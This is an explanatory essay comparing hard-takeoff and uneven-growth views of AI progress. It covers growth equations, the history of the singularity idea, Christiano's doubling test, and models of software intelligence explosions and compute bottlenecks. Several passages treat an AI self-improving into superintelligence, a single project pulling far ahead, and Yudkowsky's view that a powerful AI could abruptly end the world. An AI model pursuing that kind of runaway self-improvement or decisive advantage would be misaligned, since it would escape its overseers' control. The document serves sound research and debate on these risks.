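# Sudden exponential takeoff or uneven, fractal growth: which better describes technological progress

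## The two patterns and how to tell them apart

Technological progress is growth in what people can make and do and in how cheaply they can do it. Researchers measure it by quantities such as output per person, the price of computation and the strength of chess programs. They disagree about how it will continue, especially in artificial intelligence (AI). One camp expects each advance to speed up the next until progress becomes sudden and runaway, which its members call a "hard takeoff" or "the singularity". The other camp sees progress as uneven at every scale, with spurts, stalls and false starts, and expects the same of AI. Some people call this pattern "fractal" growth.

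Both labels are loose. Much of what people call exponential takeoff isn't exponential, and "fractal" in this debate is mostly a synonym for "bumpy".

### Four shapes of growth

Economists often write the rate of change of a growing quantity A as dA/dt = kA^r, where k sets the pace and r sets how strongly A feeds back into its own growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord sorts the cases by r. When r is 0, A gains the same amount every period, and growth is linear. When r is 1, the gain is proportional to A, and growth is exponential, with a constant percentage rate and a constant doubling time. When r is greater than 1, the percentage rate rises as A rises, and growth is hyperbolic. The formula for hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

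The S-curve, or logistic curve, includes a term that slows growth: dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. The second term is tiny at first, so growth starts out almost exponential. The curve then passes an inflection point, where acceleration turns into deceleration, and levels off at the ceiling K.

Every quantity in the table starts at 1. The linear one gains 1 each period, the exponential one doubles each period, the hyperbolic one equals 10 divided by the number of periods remaining, and the S-curve nearly doubles each period at first but has a ceiling of 100.

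| Periods elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.4 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.7 | 14 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 2 | 24 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 2.5 | 39 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 | 3.3 | 56 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 5 | 72 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 10 | 84 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | no finite value | 91 |

For the first three periods, the S-curve is hard to tell from the exponential (7.5 against 8), and nobody could estimate its ceiling from those figures alone. The hyperbola is the lowest of the four curves until period 9, when it draws level with the straight line. But its growth rate rises from 11% in the first period to 100% in the ninth, and nearly all its growth comes in the tenth. It reaches 100 at time 9.9 and 1,000 at time 9.99, and overtakes the exponential less than a hundredth of a period before time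 10.

The exponential has no such final period. After a thousand rows, the number in its column is enormous but finite, and the last doubling takes as long as the first. The computer scientist Ed Felten makes this point in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A bank account at 1% interest doubles in about 70 years, an economy growing 3% a year in about 23, and computing capacity under Moore's law in about 18 months. All three are exponential and differ only in speed. A literal singularity would need the doubling time to shrink to zero, and Felten knows of no theoretical basis for expecting that.

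So "exponential singularity" combines two incompatible ideas, though the mixture is common. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that "we are now in the singularity" and also placed the transition on "one crazy exponential" curve with no decisive tipping point. That can't be right as mathematics, although it is fine as a remark about how fast things feel.

Growth can also be super-exponential without being hyperbolic, a case that the simple formula with its power r leaves out. If A grows at a rate proportional to A log(A), its percentage growth rate keeps rising forever, yet A is finite at every date. The same is true of something that grows 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on. Ord argues that this kind of growth is more likely than hyperbolic growth for AI that improves itself, because every round of improvement takes some time.

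He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Modellers who use hyperbolas think the formula will stop fitting sometime before the date when it reaches infinity. It can still describe growth well up to that point, just as an exponential can describe the start of an S-curve well.

### Where the singularity idea came from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technology in 1958, in the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, arguing that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than any human at all such activities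 could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

The writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularized the term, especially with a 1993 essay in which he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, published his "law of accelerating returns" in 2001 and the book *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. On his account, each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, which gives exponential growth. Successful technologies then attract more resources, so the rate of growth itself grows exponentially. When particular methods reach their limits, new ones take over. This growth is double-exponential, and Kurzweil preferred that model because it is the middle ground described above. Although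 he is the person most closely associated with the technological singularity, he thought a mathematical one unlikely, and Ord quotes him on how hard it is to explain getting "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

By the time of Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a survey from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the term had picked up nine meanings. Three of them dominate:

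- Accelerating change, the view of Kurzweil and others, is exponential or faster growth in technology, with economic and social change in its train.
- A prediction horizon, Vinge's idea, is a point past which people cannot foresee events, because change is too rapid or because something smarter than they are is making the decisions.
- An intelligence explosion, Good's idea, is a strong feedback loop in which smarter systems build smarter systems, up to superintelligence.

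The remaining six are technology that speeds its own development, the arrival of superintelligence by any route, a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis brought on by growing complexity, the inflection point of a giant S-curve, and infinite progress in finite time. Sandberg found few, if any, people who thought the last one plausible.

These meanings of "singularity" conflict. Kurzweil extends his curves past the arrival of superhuman machines, where Vinge held that prediction fails. Anyone who uses the word for the inflection point of an S-curve is forecasting a slowdown. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad examines the narrower, more testable claim that AI agents able to improve themselves will soon surpass the average person's intelligence by orders of magnitude. He rejects it, arguing that its defenders have not supported their assumptions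 about growth.

### Hard and soft takeoff

"Takeoff" is the transition from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. A hard takeoff lasts hours to months and often happens inside one project, which outstrips all others. A soft takeoff is spread over years and many organisations, with large effects on the world along the way. Definitions vary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts minutes to days as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow. The economist Robin Hanson is a leading opponent of hard takeoff, but according to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an online collection of such definitions, he has argued that AI could make the economy double on a timescale of months. He denies that one project would pull far ahead of the others.

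The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that avoids arguments over what counts as "human-level". Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. If no one-year doubling comes, there is no takeoff. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the roughly 3% the world is used to, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be far faster than modern growth.

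The test can also be run on the past, using other periods in the same one-to-four ratio. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* did this with estimates of world output and found two apparent failures. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, with no sign of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less. The Industrial Revolution passed the test. Estimates for prehistory are based on little evidence, so I would not rely on the two failures, but by this measure no abrupt takeoff has happened in the last five thousand years.

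*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually and still fail the test. Suppose the AI part of the economy begins at a thousandth of the size of the rest and quadruples every year, while the rest stands still. When the AI part reaches half the size of the rest, total output is only 1.5 times what it was at the start. A year later it is 3 times. Output has doubled within a year without having doubled over the previous four, so the test counts this as a "fast" takeoff even though AI grew at a steady exponential rate throughout.

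Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of hard takeoff, doubts that economic statistics would ever record the acceleration. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate, he expects world output to stay near its trend until a sufficiently powerful AI abruptly ends the world. If he is right, steady output is weak evidence about what is coming. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing on her blog Planned Obsolescence, prefers to ask how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would fit into one calendar year after AI has automated science. In her account, people who expect a fast takeoff think centuries' worth would arrive within months or even days, while those who expect a slow one think the world would become unrecognisable within years. She suspects that many sceptics expect a modest speed-up or none.

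### What "fractal" means

In the strict sense, a fractal is a shape that reveals more irregularity of the same kind however far it is magnified, whereas an ordinary curve eventually looks like a straight line. In a record of something changing over time, the similarity between scales is statistical, meaning that a short stretch has the same mix of ups and downs as a long one once the axes are rescaled.

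A random walk, which moves up or down at each step on the toss of a coin, is the standard example. Its typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of time, so one month of it looks like four months when stretched fourfold in width and twofold in height. Other fractal records have exponents other than one half, which analysts can estimate from data. "Technological progress is fractal" could therefore be a precise claim that one such exponent holds over periods from, say, weeks to decades. The pattern would hold only over some range of scales, just as a coastline is fractal only down to about the size of a sand grain.

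The loose sense is weaker. It means only that fast and slow stretches occur at every time scale, so a good decade contains bad years and a good year contains slow months. The physicist Theodore Modis has proposed one mechanism, in which large S-curves are made up of smaller ones. Neither sense determines the long-run trend. Growth can be uneven around a straight line, an exponential or a hyperbola, so the choice between "exponential" and "fractal" is less clear-cut than it sounds.

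### How fast, how continuous, how smooth

People arguing about takeoff tend to confuse speed, continuity and smoothness. Speed is the time between two levels of capability. Continuity concerns the size of single steps. Katja Grace, who has studied past jumps in technology, calls an advance a discontinuity when it is well above the level expected from past progress, and measures its size in years of progress at the previous rate. If a score has been rising 5 points a year and one new system adds 50, that is a ten-year discontinuity. Smoothness is how steady the rate of progress is from one period to the next.

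Speed, continuity and smoothness can combine in almost any way. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, treats speed and continuity separately in its textbook. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the one a millimetre away but the slope is still steep. The comparison describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years, with no jump. Conversely, progress that makes one large leap and then plateaus for a long time is discontinuous and slow. Economic growth with booms and recessions is continuous but not smooth.

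People often say "slow" when they mean "continuous", which makes this worse. As *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues, a smooth takeoff may well be quicker in calendar time than a sudden one.

Grace's definition also leaves room for judgement, because someone has to choose which period of past progress to extrapolate. A forecaster in 1800 who extended the previous century's progress would have predicted the next century's badly, even though no single invention of the 1800s necessarily counts as a jump.

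### What each pattern predicts

Both patterns can include a year of very rapid progress, but they differ in what follows. If growth is accelerating toward a takeoff, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so people who extrapolate the old trend keep guessing too low. If growth is uneven, progress slows after the spurt, and forecasters guess too high at some times and too low at others. Speeding up one step of the work should also expose a bottleneck in another. On the hard-takeoff view, AI clears the bottlenecks too, and the leading project pulls further ahead.

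A single observation rarely distinguishes the two patterns. Ord notes that somewhat richer equations than the ones above allow a quantity to dip for a while before it shoots upward, so a stall does not rule out a runaway process. Steady progress can also look sudden. In what Sandberg calls a "linear takeover", machine ability climbs in a straight line from far below the human level. Observers notice little for a long time because they are poor at telling one very weak system from another, and are surprised when the line crosses the narrow band between the dullest and the brightest person. A run of shortening doubling times is better evidence for a runaway process, and repeated returns to an ordinary rate are better evidence for uneven growth, but identifying either requires a long record.

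### The shape depends on the scale

They also need an agreed unit. Chess has one of the longest performance records in AI, and its players are rated on the Elo scale. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should expect to score 64% of the available game points. From the 1980s on, the ratings of the best programs rose roughly linearly, although the computing power behind them grew exponentially, according to another post in the Princeton CITP series. Felten took this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, since exponential growth in inputs had produced only linear growth in output.

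Some readers objected that the line was an artefact of the scale. Elo is logarithmic, so a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. At the historical pace of about 50 points a year, the odds of beating a fixed opponent improve by roughly a third each year and double about every two and a half years. The same results therefore show linear progress in Elo and exponential progress in the odds of winning.

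In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten accepts the arithmetic but defends Elo as the natural measure, because chess officials adopted it long before this argument and the US federation divides players into classes that each span 200 points. But how people like to sort players doesn't establish how much better one player is than another, and Ord regards the odds-based strength as more fundamental. I can't see what further fact about chess would settle the disagreement.

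Some features, such as a ceiling, do survive a change of scale. Felten imagines a player who errs on 1% of moves in fifty-move games. This player gets through half the games without a mistake and so scores at least 25% against a perfect opponent, which means perfect play is at most about 200 Elo points above the player's rating. Estimates he cited in 2018 put perfect play near 3,600 and the best programs at 3,400 to 3,500, so he expected the line to flatten soon on either scale. An approach to infinity at a finite date also survives, at least when one scale is the logarithm of the other, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

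But an infinity can also come from the measure alone. If a system's reliability reaches 100% on some date, its average time between failures becomes infinite on that date, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes. Unevenness also depends on the measure, but only partly. Flat stretches and declines appear on every scale that ranks the systems in the same order, while the choice of scale can change which of two spurts is larger.

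## Mathematical models of AI that improves itself

Most mathematical models of self-improving AI start from the growth equation of the previous section, dA/dt = kA^r, where A is some measure of the AI's capability or efficiency. Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, which is about 1.4 times as long when r is ½ and half as long when r is 2. When r is 2, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period because the doubling times keep halving.

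Any r above 1 leads to a singularity, but it may be a long way off. The time until it arrives is 1/(g(r − 1)), where g is the growth rate at the start. If g is 100% a year, the singularity is a little under three years away when r is 1.35 and twenty years away when r is 1.05. Because small differences in r change the timing so much, modellers have tried to derive it from things they can measure.

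### From human researchers to AI researchers

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe ordinary technological progress: dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β). Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues have documented across many industries.

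If the number of researchers is fixed and β is positive, technology's percentage growth rate falls over time. Jones attributed the steady exponential growth of technology to population growth, which kept supplying more researchers. Michael Kremer had already used a similar feedback loop between people and ideas to model very long-run population growth.

AI could strengthen this feedback, because a more efficient program lets the same computers run more copies of it. If C is the amount of computing power and A is the efficiency of the software, the research workforce is C × A. Substituting this for L gives dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β). If C is fixed, this is the standard equation with r = 1 + λ − β. r is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, that is, when the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

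Ord points out that the A in this derivation measures efficiency, so the model describes a growing number of equally clever AI researchers. He calls that a "labour explosion" and treats it as a rough lower bound, since the AI could also spend some of its effort on becoming cleverer. But the derivation assumes that AI can already do everything a human researcher does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops that assumption. In its model, better technology has two separate effects. It yields more AI research per unit of computing power, and it shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The tasks are complements, so a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Efficiency gains alone would therefore leave the human-only tasks as a bottleneck.

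### A fizzle and an explosion

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, works through both outcomes in a toy model. Progress consists of writing papers, and each AI writes one paper a month. The hardware never changes, but every time efficiency doubles, it can run twice as many AIs. The first doubling takes two papers. In the fizzle, each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, and in the explosion it takes one and a half times as many. Extending both cases to a fourth doubling gives these figures:

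| Doubling | AIs at work | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months taken | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the fizzle, they get harder faster than the workforce grows, so each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. In the explosion, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so the times add up to 8 months, at which point the formula reaches infinity. The dividing line between the two is where the research needed for each doubling is twice what the last one needed. In Jones's terms, λ is 1 in both cases, while β is 1.58 in the fizzle and 0.58 in the explosion, so r is 0.42 in the fizzle and 1.42 in the explosion.

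Software progress can be fast even if it fizzles. In another of Forethought's examples, the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes about 35% longer, but software would still become roughly thirty times better in a bit under a year. Forethought very tentatively compares this with the annual improvement of leading AI systems in 2025 from hardware, spending and software combined.

Forethought also thinks that people might keep growth close to exponential by adding barriers when progress seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened restrictions during the COVID pandemic. Growth would then be uneven because of these interventions rather than the technology itself.

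### Why each round has to get shorter

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a simple model of a runaway process in 1985. In it, AI does the research that keeps Moore's law going, so each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, the one after that half a year, and so on. These times add up to 4 years, at which point computing speed becomes infinite.

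The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that a singularity does not require machines to double in speed each time. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the waiting times shrink in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and add up to about 1.6 times the first wait. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the proportions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity. Neither model is a forecast, because in practice it has taken more and more people and money to keep Moore's law going, and chip factories take time to build.

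Ord's paper generalises these results by replacing kA^r with any function f(A) and asking how long A takes to become infinite. Each small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), so the total time is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. If this total is finite, there is a singularity, and Ord calls this the "blow-up condition". The function f must also stay positive all the way up, or growth would stop partway.

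The borderline case is f(A) = A log A, the previous section's example of super-exponential growth without a singularity. The integral is infinite here, and A squares at regular intervals, taking as long to go from 10 to 100 as from 100 to 10,000 or from 10,000 to 100 million. Ord suggests that A log A could describe a community of A researchers in which each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. But in equations of this type, only a narrow range of functions produces growth that is faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. Raising the logarithm to the power 1.01 brings the singularity back, while a modest amount of duplicated effort would push growth below exponential.

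Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity, and this happens in many more cases once the model allows for delays. Differential equations treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can help. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres away. The volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound has to cross the gap each time. In AI, each round of improvement could take months or years. If all rounds are equally long, only a finite number can happen by any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so there can be no singularity however large the gains become. The rule f(A) = A², which gives hyperbolic growth in a continuous model, gives only double-exponential growth when improvement comes in fixed rounds.

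A singularity therefore requires the rounds to get shorter. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times of successive rounds, and let ΔA be the gain in each. By Ord's theorem, there is a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity.

Meeting one condition, by however wide a margin, does not make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, the gains are huge, but the rounds take infinitely long in total, so there is no singularity. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A, the gains keep shrinking but still add up to infinity, and the total time is finite, so A reaches infinity in finite time.

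This makes shortening doubling times harder to use as evidence of a singularity. If each round of improvement took six months and brought a larger gain than the last, doubling times would shrink toward zero. Most people would call this a runaway process, but it would have no singularity.

Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero. They range from decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, through months for a better way of training large models, to seconds for rewriting the "scaffold" of software around a model. The very short loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of gains quickly if nothing else changes. If there is a floor on generation time, and each round multiplies A by about the same factor, he expects the following course:

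- At first, progress is exponential at the pace of human research.
- As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall toward machine speed and the growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
- Once generation times reach their floor, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
- Eventually A nears some ceiling and the curve turns out to be an S-curve.

The ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence. Ord mentions that it could be set by the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, or by flaws in the AI that began the process. He therefore thinks that in the most likely kind of intelligence explosion, steady growth accelerates temporarily, becomes steady again and then reaches a plateau.

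He does not find this reassuring. If AI merely made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Safety research and public institutions would have a tenth of the time to adjust to each advance, unless AI sped them up too. A company only months ahead of its rivals could also have a much larger advantage in capability than the same lead would give at the human pace.

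### Estimates of the loop's strength

Whether AI research would accelerate depends on how λ compares with β. Forethought uses the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Forethought calls this ratio r, but it differs from the exponent r in the standard equation. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, so either can be used to tell whether progress speeds up or slows down.

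The best data come from computer vision. The research group Epoch AI compared growth in the efficiency of image-recognition systems with growth in the number of researchers and put the ratio at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for solvers for logical satisfiability problems. Forethought raised its estimate to between 1 and 4, mainly because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had relied on ever-growing hardware. It concluded that a software intelligence explosion, with hardware fixed, was "at least decently likely" once AI could do all the research.

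Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, set out the adjustments one at a time:

| Step | Returns ratio afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Gains from fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolds | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new hardware scales with easy gains to pick | 1.7 |
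| Returns decline as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The final figure is only slightly above 1, and the adjustments are much larger than the amount by which it exceeds 1. The first adjustment doubles the ratio, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the result would be about 0.6, and progress would clearly fizzle out. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge the uncertainty and use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in their simulations.

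Their equations extend Jones's by splitting research effort into labour and computing power for experiments, with an exponent α for the importance of labour. The returns ratio becomes λα/β, which is 1.2 at their median values of 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β. The simulation begins when AI can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that this would speed up software progress by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. The factor is far below 900 (30 × 30) because of duplicated work and the need for experiments. They also guess that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits, and they make the returns ratio fall steadily to zero as it approaches them.

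Their simulation gives AI roughly a 60% chance of making more than three years of progress within one year, and roughly a 20% chance of making more than ten. Within four months, the chances are about 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" is the recent annual gain from hardware and software together, though in the simulation all of it has to come from software. They think thirty years of progress in one year would require a change of paradigm or implausibly large gains in efficiency.

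Much of this speed comes from the initial jump rather than from later acceleration. With every parameter at its median, Davidson and Houlden's update rule gives about 26 doublings of software in the first year, equal to a little over three years of ordinary progress. But the pace peaks after about eight doublings, at roughly a sixth above where it started, and then declines. The more dramatic runs require returns to stay high until software nears limits that are far off. Davidson and Houlden call the model "a back-of-the-envelope calculation" and have little confidence in the exact numbers. They also leave out any pause for safety checks or legal review.

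Other models add more feedback loops. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and technology, and 80% for producing more chips. The two loops with higher odds would run more slowly because they involve physical production.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine feedback loops between fields of research with an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth is explosive if the loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so two loops that are each too weak to cause explosive growth can cause it together. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere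 produce a singularity within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. But the growth equation behind the result has no minimum generation time, so Ord's objection applies. The six-year figure is better read as a sign that growth would accelerate strongly than as a prediction of when it would become infinite.

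In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the loop's strength in 2026. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They find that tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to the index. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, so for progress to sustain its own acceleration, those seven points would have to triple research effort in turn, which requires about 15% more research productivity per point. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, so seven points do not quite double research effort. The loop is therefore too weak to sustain acceleration by itself, though they think it has been getting stronger.

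Cunningham and colleagues also explain how this loop could produce growth in spurts. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needs no computing at all, the total falls only by half. Progress is rapid for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as efficient. They think such spurts are likely because AI is better at work whose results are easy to check. A feedback loop could therefore produce runaway growth for a time, even if growth is uneven over a longer period.

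### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The most serious objection to a software-only explosion is that AI researchers need computing power to run experiments, and a million extra researchers would have to share the same machines. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is exactly 1. With labour and computing power equally important, a hundredfold increase in labour then multiplies research effort by ten, and further increases keep helping. If σ is ½ instead, research effort can never more than double, however many researchers are added.

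Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for an explosion in each case. In Jones's symbols, it is as follows:

- If σ is above 1, λ must be larger than β, as in the simplest model.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ times labour's share of research must be larger than β.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances.

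The last condition is very hard to meet. If it held, a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They then estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became cheaper relative to wages, these companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which means that computing power and researchers can easily substitute for each other. But researchers may need experiments near the size of the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages, even as computing power got cheaper. On that assumption, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra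 researchers are useless without extra experiments.

So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. Based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%. Assuming the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were constant, but a change over the decade could badly distort the second estimate. In their joint paper with Cunningham, Whitfill and Wu call their earlier findings inconclusive.

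Forethought gives several reasons to think that AI researchers could get around the shortage. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more of them. With abundant labour, researchers could also design experiments better, avoid more bugs and stop tests once the result is clear. They could concentrate on prompting and scaffolds, which need little computing power. They could also extrapolate from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

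Whitfill and Wu's second model undercuts the first of these replies. If the experiments that matter are always near the frontier, better algorithms don't let developers run more of them, because developers use the same algorithms to make the frontier models bigger or better. Davidson and Houlden accept that rising computing power has not increased the number of near-frontier experiments, but they argue that software improved quickly anyway, so a fixed number of them may be less of an obstacle than it seems.

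The reply about small experiments looks stronger. Whitfill and Wu's condition for σ below 1 assumes that AI is no better than people at extrapolating from small tests to large models. If AI keeps getting better at this, the effective number of frontier experiments grows even on fixed hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) treats this as an open question, because small experiments may reveal little about what works at very large scales. It still finds that a software-driven explosion is consistent with the existing evidence.

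Training time is a related problem. If each new system takes months to train, each generation takes at least that long. Forethought argues that developers could use part of every gain in efficiency to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain might cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the system. Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their simulation, and it hardly changed the results. This is a good answer to the claim that training time rules out several years of progress in one year, but it doesn't establish that training time can shrink toward zero, which a true singularity would require.

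### Why a few years of data cannot settle it

Automating research might not make progress explode, even if software has been improving faster than research effort has been growing. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell observes that Jones-style equations let progress become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at the same time. But no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find improvements, make them and test them, and some of those steps must wait for others.

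Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel, which rises as tools for dividing and coordinating work improve. If the limit rises at least as fast as the workforce, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs, but a slower one. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing further acceleration. Historical data can't distinguish these cases, because research in the past was usually limited by the number of researchers, not by the ways to coordinate them. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for the same period, to find the team size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

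Ord's more fundamental objection is that whether a process has a singularity depends on the entire path of f(A), or the entire sequence of generation times and gains, and any measurement covers only part of it. Returns measured over a few years could later strengthen or weaken. He still counts strong measured returns as some evidence for an explosion and weak ones as some evidence against, but he thinks people should also track whether returns are rising and how far generation times can fall. He suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

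The measurements are also too noisy to show which side of the threshold the exponent is on when it is close. If efficiency improved tenfold, an exponent of 1.05, which leads to a singularity, would raise the growth rate by 12% over that period, while an exponent of 0.95, which does not, would lower it by 11%. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty in current estimates. Forethought cites an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubles about every 8 months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months.

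Cunningham and colleagues' calibration is just as sensitive. They assume that algorithms become three times more efficient each year, but also list an estimate of ten times a year for all parts of the process combined. If the higher figure is right and everything else stays the same, each point on the capabilities index needs to add only about 7% to research productivity, so the estimated 9% is already enough.

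## Whether a single discovery could cause a sudden jump

A hard takeoff could also happen without a strong feedback loop. Intelligence may have thresholds, so that one new idea, or a small increase in some ordinary input, turns a mediocre AI system into an overwhelmingly capable one. Progress would then be sudden even if research had been getting harder until then. The people who have debated this longest rely mostly on analogies, and much of their disagreement is about which analogies fit.

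### Insight or accumulation

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued for weeks in late 2008, on the blog they then shared, about whether a single discovery could cause a sudden jump. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts and some later exchanges. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI that becomes far smarter than anything else within weeks or hours. According to the book's summary, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and Yudkowsky gave more than 10%.

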